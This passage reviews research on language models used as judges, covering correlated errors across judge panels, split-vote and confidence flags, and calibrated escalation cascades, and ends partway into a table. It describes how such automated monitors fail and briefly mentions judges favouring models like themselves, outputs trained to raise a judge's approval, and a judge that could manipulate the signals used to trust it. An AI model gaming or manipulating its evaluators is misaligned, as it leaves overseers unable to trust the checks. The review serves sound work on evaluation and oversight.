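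In all three tasks the judge answers a question instead of grading another model's output. Kohli therefore added 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test for reward models. Each item has a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and the judge has to pick the better one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that the full set has 2,985 prompts. *RewardBench* (2024) explains that each coding item pairs a correct program with one that contains a bug.

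### Measuring how often judges are wrong together

For the inference tasks, the reference label is the answer that most of the 100 people chose. On MNLI, error rates ranged from 28.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to 35.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. To measure how much two judges' errors overlap, Kohli used the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to right-or-wrong data:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

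Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two judges' error rates, and $p_{12}$ is the share of items on which both are wrong. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9%. With a phi of 0.391, the average over the panel's 36 pairs, both will be wrong on about 17%.

Putting 0.391 into the formula for the effective number of votes gives 2.18, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above about 2.6. It stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when the prompt was reworded, the order of the labels was reversed, or the sampling was made more random. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy also fell.

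### Simulating independent voters

Judges can err on the same items just because some items are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. Kohli tried to allow for this with a simulation. It divides the items into three equal groups by how much the 100 people disagreed. For each judge and group, it records how often the judge gives each label when the reference label is "true", "false" or "open". It then uses these rates to draw a separate vote from each of the nine judges on every item, takes the majority, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The simulated judges are as accurate as the real ones in each group, but their errors are otherwise independent.

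This table compares the real panel with the simulated one:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted with independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The MNLI panel did better than its average member, which was right on 67.5% of items, but no better than its best one.

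Three broad groups control for difficulty only roughly. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap on MNLI with three groups and 13.5% with ten. Human disagreement is also an imperfect guide to what language models find hard. Some of the gap that Kohli attributes to correlated judges may therefore come from differences in difficulty that the groups don't capture. This hardly matters for expert review, because the judges make the same mistakes whatever the cause.

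### Reweighting the votes

Weighting the judges' votes did not consistently improve on a plain majority, which counts every judge equally. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, assuming that judges err independently given the correct label. That assumption is false for correlated judges, and on MNLI the method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly less than the plain majority. Weighting judges by their accuracy against reference labels gave 72.2%. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

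Kohli concludes that stable methods close at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, which makes reference labels look less useful than they are. A team with such labels could give all the weight to the best judge. This would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI, but none of it on MNLI. The three gains are slightly optimistic because the judge is picked and tested on the same items.

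### Split votes as a flag

Kohli doesn't test a rule for expert review, but we can use the accuracy figures for each pattern of votes to work out how one would have done on MNLI. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. They split on the other 681, where the majority was right 63.1% of the time. So about 29 of the panel's 280 errors were unanimous, and the other 251 came from split votes.

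Experts who read every item on which the judges disagreed would catch 90% of the errors, but they would have to read 68% of the items. Of the items they read, 37% would contain errors, compared with 28% of items chosen at random, so they would find only about 1.3 times as many errors as they would by reading the same number of random items.

A team with less time could start with the closest votes. The last two columns of this table assume that experts work down from the top:

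| Votes for the winning label | Items | Panel errors | Error rate | Share of items read | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 168 | 89 | 53% | 17% | 32% |
| 6 | 176 | 68 | 39% | 34% | 56% |
| 7 | 159 | 56 | 35% | 50% | 76% |
| 8 | 178 | 38 | 21% | 68% | 90% |
| 9 | 319 | 29 | 9% | 100% | 100% |

Reviewing the 168 items with the closest votes would find 89 errors, compared with about 47 in 168 random items. The flag is useful for a small review, but that review would miss two-thirds of the errors.

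The bottom row shows why a unanimous verdict isn't proof. Kohli estimates that about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong if the judges erred independently, but 9.1% were wrong. At that rate, a team that labelled 100,000 similar items and accepted every unanimous verdict would accept about 2,900 wrong labels.

### When all nine judges are wrong

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, the judges all gave the same wrong label, so the flag misses these errors. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels. The flag would send those 22 to an expert, who could supply the correct label. Reweighting the judges' votes could not recover it, because no judge had voted for it.

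This partial protection depends on having three labels. If judges can only answer pass or fail, they all agree whenever they are all wrong, so a split-vote flag would miss every such item.

In 26 of the 51 errors, the panel wrongly labeled the two sentences a contradiction, although that was the reference label for only 16.5% of all items. If a team used these judges to count contradictions in a model's writing, errors like these would inflate the count rather than cancel out.

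### When the reference label is doubtful

Calling the panel wrong is questionable where people disagree. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the second says the person is falling to safety. People split 50-50 between "true" and "open", so neither answer is clearly a mistake.

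Nie and colleagues checked how stable the majority labels were by asking another 100 people to label 200 items from each dataset. The new majority matched the old one on 86% of MNLI items, 94% of SNLI items and 97% of AlphaNLI items. Kohli's simulated panel scores 94% on MNLI, higher than the new crowd, so it isn't a realistic target and makes the 22-point gap look larger than it should. The real panel falls short of the new crowd by about 14 points on MNLI, 16 on SNLI and 8 on AlphaNLI. These gaps are still large, although the crowd and the panel weren't scored on exactly the same items.

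Ambiguity can't explain all of the shared error, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where the better answer isn't decided by polling people, they provided 1.99.

Fixed answer keys can be wrong too. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. Six of the seven had a faulty key or more than one correct option. Bradley notes that such cases are rare and that most of the keys are right. Still, when a whole panel disagrees with a reference label, it makes sense to check the label as well as the panel.

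Ambiguous items make the split-vote flag less useful for review. Kohli found that judges tend to split on the same items as people, with a rank correlation of 0.30. Some of the items flagged for expert review therefore have no settled answer, and one expert's verdict only adds another opinion. The 37% yield probably overstates how many mistakes the experts could usefully correct.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, and takes this to suggest that the problem is specific to language models. But the comparison is biased in favour of people. The estimate comes from drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, as if each annotator voted independently, yet experts who trained together may well make the same mistakes. The human majority also defines the correct label, so mistakes that most people make aren't counted.

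### Mixing model families

An obvious remedy is to use judges from different companies. Kohli's panel already does so, and its three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines:

| Pair of judges | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| The two OpenAI judges | 0.44 |
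| The two Meta judges | 0.44 |
| Average pair from different companies | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 |

Keeping only the most accurate judge from each company left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes. Groups of seven chosen without regard to company averaged 2.09. Kohli attributes the difference to the best judges concentrating their errors on the same hard items.

The judges differ, but knowing which company made them doesn't predict well how much. Measuring the overlap in their errors works better. The most varied group of five judges provided 2.17 effective votes, almost as many as all nine, but finding that group requires reference labels.

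*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides much broader evidence from more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards and ratings of job applicants' résumés. For the leaderboards, the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on Helm, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 shared more than 99% of their wrong answers on Helm, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

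Their regressions suggest that using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes a little. On Helm, models from the same company agreed on about 2 percentage points more of their joint errors, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 14 points more. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added only about 5.

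Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it gave them no credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

### Better models with more similar mistakes

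Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. To find out whether their mistakes are alike, we have to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did so with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. If chance agreement is 80% and actual agreement is 90%, then $\kappa$ is 0.5. The researchers calculated both quantities from the probabilities that the models gave to each option, so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

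They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

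If this trend also holds for judging, a panel of stronger judges would make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors would be unanimous. Flagging split votes would then catch a smaller share of the errors. This is only a plausible guess, because Goel and colleagues didn't measure unanimous errors and their similarity results come from multiple-choice questions.

### Why effective votes don't determine recall

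The effective number of votes depends only on correlations between pairs of judges, while a flag depends on how the whole panel votes. Here are two invented panels of three judges that each mark 100 outputs as right or wrong:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs all three judge correctly | 0 | 25 |
| Outputs exactly one misjudges | 75 | 0 |
| Outputs exactly two misjudge | 0 | 75 |
| Outputs all three misjudge | 25 | 0 |
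| Error rate of each judge | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation between any two judges | 0 | 0 |
| Effective votes | 3 | 3 |
| Errors by majority vote | 25 | 75 |
| Recall of a split-vote flag | 0% | 100% |

Both panels have three effective votes, and every pair of judges looks independent. Yet the flag misses all of Panel 1's errors and catches all of Panel 2's. Real panels aren't this extreme, but the example shows why a team has to count unanimous errors directly.

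*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) makes the same point about questions that every model fails. With three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often this happens. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. In a smaller pool, using only one model per company didn't remove the excess.

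The rate of joint failure also limits the accuracy of any method for choosing among the models' answers. If all the models fail on the same 5.2% of problems, no vote or selection rule can get more than 94.8% right. The limit for Kohli's panel is 94.9%, far above its actual accuracy of 72.0%, because at least one judge voted for the reference label on 229 of the panel's 280 errors. But it is hard to know which judge to believe. Chen tested four programs that choose a model for each question, and they captured almost none of the possible gain over the best single model.

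The form of the question also mattered. When the science questions in Chen's set had multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, all the models got the same 10 wrong. If dozens of models choose from a few options, at least one is likely to guess correctly, and one lucky guess is enough to split a panel and raise a flag. Judges that must describe an error in their own words might therefore fail together more often than judges that choose a label. However, the counts are small, and a panel of five language models marked the free-text answers, so shared marking errors could have affected the result.

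### A legal test with newer models

The judges in Kohli's panel include fairly old models such as GPT-4o, but newer models also share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

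When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. This may overstate the overlap if the average includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. The models' answers clustered by accuracy more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

All the models failed the same five questions, but Manrique and colleagues don't attribute all five failures to the models. One question required a document that the models didn't have, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a disputed point of doctrine. On the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", but models tended to choose a specific answer instead.

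The published counts from Kohli's panel also allow a rough check on the arithmetic. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, at least one was wrong on 205, and the majority was wrong on about 48. Even if the models all chose the same wrong option on the five questions that every model got wrong, they would be split on the other 43 errors. Lawyers who read only the split questions would then catch about 90% of the errors by reading 67% of the questions, almost the same result as on MNLI. They would find 43 errors, while a random selection of the same size would contain about 32.

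## A judge's stated confidence as a guide to its errors

A single judge is cheaper than a panel, which needs several judges for every item. A team can ask the judge to state its confidence in each verdict and send the lowest-confidence verdicts to experts. Lail, of the company Composo AI, tested this rule in a short preprint and found it did no better than choosing items at random. Other tests are more favourable, at least for tasks where each item has one right answer. But even strong judges state high confidence in many of their wrong verdicts.

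### Predicting how experts would divide

Lail's method combines the judge's prediction of how experts would divide between the labels with any expert labels the item already has. The prediction counts as a certain number of imaginary labels, and Lail calls this number the trust. If the judge predicts that 80% of experts would answer yes, and the trust is 5, the prediction counts as four yes labels and one no. If two real experts have answered yes and three no, the totals are six yes and four no, so the estimate falls to 60%.

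In symbols, for a prediction $\hat q$, a trust of $\lambda$ and $n$ real labels with counts $c$, the estimate $m$ is

$$m = \frac{\lambda \hat q + c}{\lambda + n}$$

A small regression sets how much to trust the judge's prediction on each item. It uses existing labels to learn where the judge's predictions fit well or badly. Some of its inputs come from the judge, such as its stated confidence and how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded. Another input, familiarity, comes from outside the judge and measures how close an item's text is to the texts of labelled items. If the judge's predictions tend to be worse for items with few labelled neighbours, the regression lowers the trust for those items.

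As with an ensemble, the entropy of the estimate is the sum of the disagreement expected among the experts and the judge's ignorance of how they divide. Here are four invented items with yes-or-no labels, with entropy in bits and each figure rounded separately:

| Item | Estimate | Trust | Real labels | Total | Expected disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentious, many labels | 50% yes | 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
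| Less contentious, no labels | 80% yes | 5 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Confident, familiar topic | 95% yes | 5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Confident, unfamiliar topic | 95% yes | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Total uncertainty depends only on the estimate, not on how much evidence supports it. Ranking by total uncertainty rather than ignorance therefore moves the contentious item from last place to first, although ten experts have already labelled it and an eleventh label would change little.

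The judge makes the same confident prediction in the bottom two rows. If both predictions are wrong, ranking by ignorance sends the one on the unfamiliar topic to the experts first, which a confidence flag could not do. The mistake on the familiar topic still ranks low, so the method can find confident errors only on unfamiliar topics.

### Dice with known odds

Lail tested the method against an exact reference by writing descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, each with its own odds. A quarter of the descriptions gave no information about the odds, and the rest gave weak, directional or strong hints. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, predicted how 100 rolls would come out and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The error, which runs from 0 to 2, is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and true probabilities. Lail also measured how much the predictions varied across three wordings of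 the prompt.

| Description | Average error | Average stated confidence | Variation across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 | 0.0002 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.0008 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 | 0.0018 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 | 0.0006 |

In Lail's paper, the judge's confidence was highest when it had no information and low when its predictions were almost exact. Across individual dice, confidence correlated with error at +0.22, so higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. Sending experts the dice on which the judge was least confident did no better than sending dice chosen at random, although the margin of error was wide. The paper gives two different error values for the directional descriptions.

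When the judge had no information, it sensibly predicted equal odds, and it may have been expressing confidence in that choice. But that doesn't explain its confidence of 14.8 for nearly perfect predictions. Reversing the scale wouldn't fix the problem either, because the judge made equally large errors at confidences of 0.4 and 90.9.

Lail's estimates did much better. Estimated ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the judge's true error and at only 0.08 with the true disagreement. However, the regression received the level of each description as its familiarity input, which directly indicated how much the judge could know. Real outputs rarely come with such a label. Total uncertainty also correlated with error, at 0.57, because a judge that predicts equal odds when it is ignorant produces high entropy in just those cases.

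### Choosing sentence pairs for experts

Lail's second experiment used the ChaosNLI sentence pairs. Lail gave the method between 0 and 10 labels for each pair and set aside half of each pair's 100 labels to measure error. The judge's predictions had an average error of 0.458, about three times the difference expected by chance between two groups of 50 people. Its stated confidence averaged 90.3.

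Each rule then picked a tenth of the pairs to receive expert labels:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest expected benefit from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest total uncertainty after adding existing labels | 6.9 |

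Total uncertainty and stated confidence did no better than random choice. The figure of 15.0 is tentative because the ignorance rule came out ahead in an exploratory comparison of seven rules, which favours whichever rule did well by chance. The gain is also small in absolute terms, at about 0.05 per chosen pair. Lail had planned to test the rule based on expected benefit, and its lead of 4.5 over total uncertainty had a 95% interval of −2.2 to 9.4, which includes zero.

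Counting labels worked just as well because the regression assigned about the same trust to every prediction, equivalent to roughly five labels. The amount of evidence for an item then depends only on how many labels it has, so the ignorance ranking largely follows that number. Lail suggests that short, crowdsourced sentence pairs are too alike for the judge's familiarity with them to vary much. A better test would use items from subjects both familiar and unfamiliar to the judge, each with many expert labels. Lail says that no public dataset has both this range of subjects and enough expert labels.

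When a team reviews a batch of new outputs, none of them has labels yet, so label counts can't rank them. If trust is also equal, ranking by ignorance gives nearly the same order as ranking by total uncertainty, which was no better than chance on ChaosNLI. The method's value for new outputs therefore depends on familiarity, which the experiment barely tested.

Lail's simulations give some idea of how much familiarity could add. In one, where the accuracy of the judge's predictions varied and its stated confidence was pure noise, the regression's advantage over total uncertainty fell from about 50 percentage points to 3.6, measured against the best possible choice of items. Adding a moderately good familiarity signal raised the advantage to 23.5 points. When stated confidence was reliably backwards, the regression learned to reverse it, so a team with enough labels to discover the pattern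 can use even misleading confidence. These figures depend heavily on how Lail built the simulation.

Each experiment with a real judge used only one model and one prompt design, so the results don't show that stated confidence always fails. Lail also notes that the method has no defence against a judge that manipulates the signals the method uses to decide how much to trust it.

### Verdicts with one right answer

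*JEV-as-a-Judge* offers the best counter-evidence from a current model. The study asked GPT-6 Astra for a verdict and a probability for every label, then measured how well these probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones. It used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict, which is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The AUROC was 0.89 on RewardBench, 0.91 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, and 0.83 on factual question answering.

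A judge with a high AUROC can still make many errors with high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that GPT-6 had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 41% of its errors on RewardBench and 25% on JudgeBench. Experts who read every judgment below 0.9 would catch the other 59% and 75%. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they would catch 47% of the errors on RewardBench and 32% on JudgeBench. Some of the missed cases may be due to faulty reference labels, since human checks found many such labels in the factual questions.

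On one task, stated confidence was no guide to errors. Three judges had to decide whether 200 free-text responses contained false claims, with no source to check the claims against. They agreed with human labels only 54–56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96.

The kind of uncertainty probably explains some of the gap between these results and Lail's. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 uncertainty measures on models that answered questions. It scored each measure on how well it ranked the answers, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Stated confidence scored 0.61, the second-best result, when each question had one right answer, but only 0.26, the worst result, when questions had several valid answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". A judge that grades summaries or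 advice faces many cases with several valid answers.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* that models answer badly when asked directly why they are uncertain. They told 18 models to say whether a question lacked necessary information or was beyond the model's abilities. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 at recognising flawed questions but only 29 at recognising its own limits. This supports Lail's choice to estimate ignorance from labels rather than from the judge's own account.

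### Correcting the numbers

Judges tend to be overconfident, as *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found in a test of 14 models on JudgeBench. The problem isn't universal. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and although several gave worse probabilities than a calibrated random guesser, two did better than the human tester.

The wording of the prompt makes a large difference to how well a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, told judges that they had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and asked them to argue for both verdicts before choosing. On checks of factual accuracy, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.7 to 9.1 for GPT-5.4. The warning produced almost all of this improvement.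 Newer models kept their accuracy under the longer prompt, while older ones lost nearly two percentage points.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily help a flag catch more errors. If a warning lowers every confidence score by ten points, experts who review the least confident tenth of verdicts will see the same items as before. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a correction that preserves the order of the scores can't change how well they separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Such a correction helps only if the team uses a fixed threshold, such as accepting every verdict above 0.8.

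A correction to a judge's stated confidence may not carry over to a new task. Afrin and Shihab had judges grade answers in eight areas, including mathematics, summaries and code. Eight small judges' raw probabilities had an average squared error of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. A correction fitted on one area did harm in 34% of cases when the researchers applied it to another. A simpler correction fitted on 16 labels from the new area did harm in 9%.

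### Token probabilities

A team can use the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no" as it wrote its verdict, instead of asking it for a number. This was long the standard advice, but it is becoming harder to follow because, according to Hsiao, Claude models have never provided these probabilities and Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.0 Pro. In Hsiao's tests on GPT models, stated confidence became the more reliable signal from GPT-5.2 onwards in cases where human raters disagreed.

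Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, found token probabilities almost useless for detecting errors by judges that write an analysis before their verdict. With GPT-4.1-mini, more than 99% of the probabilities were above 0.999, and the AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.52 on three public datasets. For three Qwen3.5 models it was between 0.32 and 0.49, so errors tended to have higher probabilities than correct verdicts. This is probably because the analysis has already settled the verdict, which makes the final word easy to predict whether the analysis is right or wrong.

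Qi and colleagues therefore examined the judge's analysis, mainly by counting how many of its steps agreed with the verdict. In their company's checks of generated text with GPT-5.4-mini, this method flagged 17–23% of verdicts on three factual questions and caught 71–88% of the errors. But it depends on the analysis containing steps that contradict the verdict. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the reasoning largely supported the wrong verdict in 59% of the errors.

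### Errors that a judge repeats

The more consistently a judge makes an error, the less likely repeated calls are to expose it. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on an item 70% of the time, ten calls will all return that verdict only about 3% of the time. If the rate is 99%, all ten will return it about 90% of the time, so repeated calls will usually miss the error.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat when answering the same trivia or science question. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. A measure of variation across samples detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92, but self-consistent ones with an AUROC of only 0.36–0.54. The second result follows largely from the definition, because these errors don't vary. More importantly, larger models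 made far fewer inconsistent errors, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If judges follow the same pattern, repeated calls will miss a growing share of their mistakes as the judges improve.

Changing how the question is presented may not help much either. Lail's judge varied least across wordings for the dice it knew nothing about. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, reversing the order of two answers changed GPT-6's verdict on 1.5% of RewardBench pairs, but GPT-6 was wrong on 7.5%, so reversal could have exposed at most a fifth of its errors there.

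A judge's internal states can reveal more of its errors than its stated confidence does. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that small classifiers trained on these states produced better-calibrated confidence than stated numbers or repeated generations, with about a tenth of the computation. Tan and colleagues tested similar classifiers and measured an AUROC of 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86–0.96 on other errors. Adding the internal states of a second language model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. This approach requires labelled training examples and access to the models' internals, which companies don't offer for most leading judges.

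The second model helped because the two often made different mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of them. Kohli found much more overlap among nine judges, but the tasks differ. An open question has many possible wrong answers, and Tan and colleagues counted a match only if both models gave the same wrong answer every time. Judges that choose between two or three labels are much more likely to make the same mistake.

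## Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

Escalation can save experts a lot of work if the judge is unsure about most of its errors. The team has to choose a confidence threshold above which it accepts verdicts without review. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the threshold so that people will agree with at least, say, 90% of the accepted verdicts. But this guarantee is an average over all accepted verdicts, so the judge could still be wrong about nearly every output of a particular kind.

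### Setting the threshold with human labels

The judges in *Trust or Escalate* compare two answers to the same prompt. The method estimates a judge's confidence by having it imitate five annotators. It shows the judge five past choices by one annotator, asks which answer that annotator would prefer, and repeats this for the other four. Confidence is the average probability the judge gives to the answer that wins overall, so it is low when the imitated annotators disagree.

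When GPT-4-turbo judged chatbot answers, this confidence measure separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for token probabilities and 0.55 for stated confidence. The AUROC was still 0.71 when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

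The threshold comes from a calibration set, which in most of the experiments had 500 items with human labels. The program starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on the items above it. Because this count could be low by luck, the program calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. For $n$ accepted items with $k$ disagreements, the bound is the largest rate $R$ for which

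$$P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of disagreements we would see among $n$ items if the true rate were $R$, and $\delta$ is the risk we accept that the calibration set is misleading. The program keeps lowering the threshold until the bound exceeds the user's chosen limit $\alpha$, then goes back one step.

Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%. At a threshold of 0.8, the judge accepts 300 calibration items and disagrees with people on 20 of them, or 6.7%. The bound is 8.9%, which is below 10%, so this threshold passes. At 0.7, the judge accepts 360 items and disagrees with people on 32 of them, or 8.9%. The bound is then 11.1%, so this threshold fails and the program keeps 0.8.

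For the chosen threshold $\lambda$, the guarantee is that

$$P(\text{judge agrees with the human majority} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of calibration set. In the example, at least nine in ten calibration sets would produce a threshold at which people agree with at least 90% of the accepted verdicts.

The method also works for a cascade, in which the cheapest judge goes first and each later judge evaluates only the items on which the earlier judges' confidence was too low for a verdict. Each judge gets its own threshold and an equal share of $\delta$. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of its judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the cascade leaves the item to people.

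Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo on real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people. The cascade accepted 63% of the items, used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of those, and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of all items. Without the calibration step, accepting every GPT-4 verdict with confidence above 0.85 met the target in only 0.1% of splits.

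The items without a verdict tended to be contentious. In a test with a 90% target, people agreed with each other 81.5% of the time on those items, compared with 90.2% on the accepted ones. Some of the items left for experts therefore have no settled answer, as with the split votes in Kohli's panel.

### How the average can hide a repeated error

The 20 disagreements in the example could have very different causes. Suppose that 12 of the 300 accepted answers cite a source that doesn't exist, and that the judge nearly always prefers such answers because they look well researched:

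| Accepted calibration items | Number | Judge disagrees with people | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| All others | 288 | 9 | 3% |
| Total | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |

The threshold passes because the calculation uses only the bottom row. If the judge then accepts 6,000 new items of the same kind, about 240 will contain an invented source. The judge will be wrong on about 220 of those, and no expert will see them, even though the guarantee holds.

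In this case the calibration set contains the evidence, because someone who read the 20 disagreements would notice that 11 had the same cause. The team could then send every answer with a citation to an expert, or set a separate threshold for those answers. This only works for types of error common enough to appear in a few hundred labelled items.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that new items come from the same distribution as the calibration items. If a team starts evaluating a different model, and invented sources make up 12% of accepted items instead of 4%, the disagreement rate rises to about 14% even though the judge and threshold haven't changed.

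Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on conversations with some chatbots and applying the thresholds to conversations with others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of splits, although at the 85% target it accepted 55% of items instead of 63%. This is reassuring for ordinary changes of model, but all the conversations came from one collection, and nobody had trained the new chatbots to please these judges.

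Training against the judge is a much harder test, because it favours whatever the judge overrates. If it raised the share of invented sources among accepted items to 50%, the judge would be wrong on about 47% of them. The judge's confidence may rise as well. Rentschler and Roberts, for example, trained their model to raise the judge's probability of "Yes", the number a threshold would use. A team that optimises outputs against a judge needs new labels and a new threshold afterwards.

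Calibration labels can also share the judge's bias. If the annotators don't look up sources, they may prefer the same 11 answers as the judge. The measured disagreement rate then falls from 6.7% to about 3%, and the program may lower the threshold and accept more items. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only agreement with the annotators, not whether they are right. Calibration could also miss the preference for lists that human raters and reward models share.

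### A fast judge backed by GPT-6

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests a cascade with current models. Its first stage is Jev, a commercial service from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The study compared Jev with 16 other judges. These figures are for Jev and three of the strongest, and the column for factual answers shows how well each judge checked short answers against supplied evidence:

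| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Factual answers | Fee per 1,000 verdicts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 92.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | $0.04 | 0.15 s |
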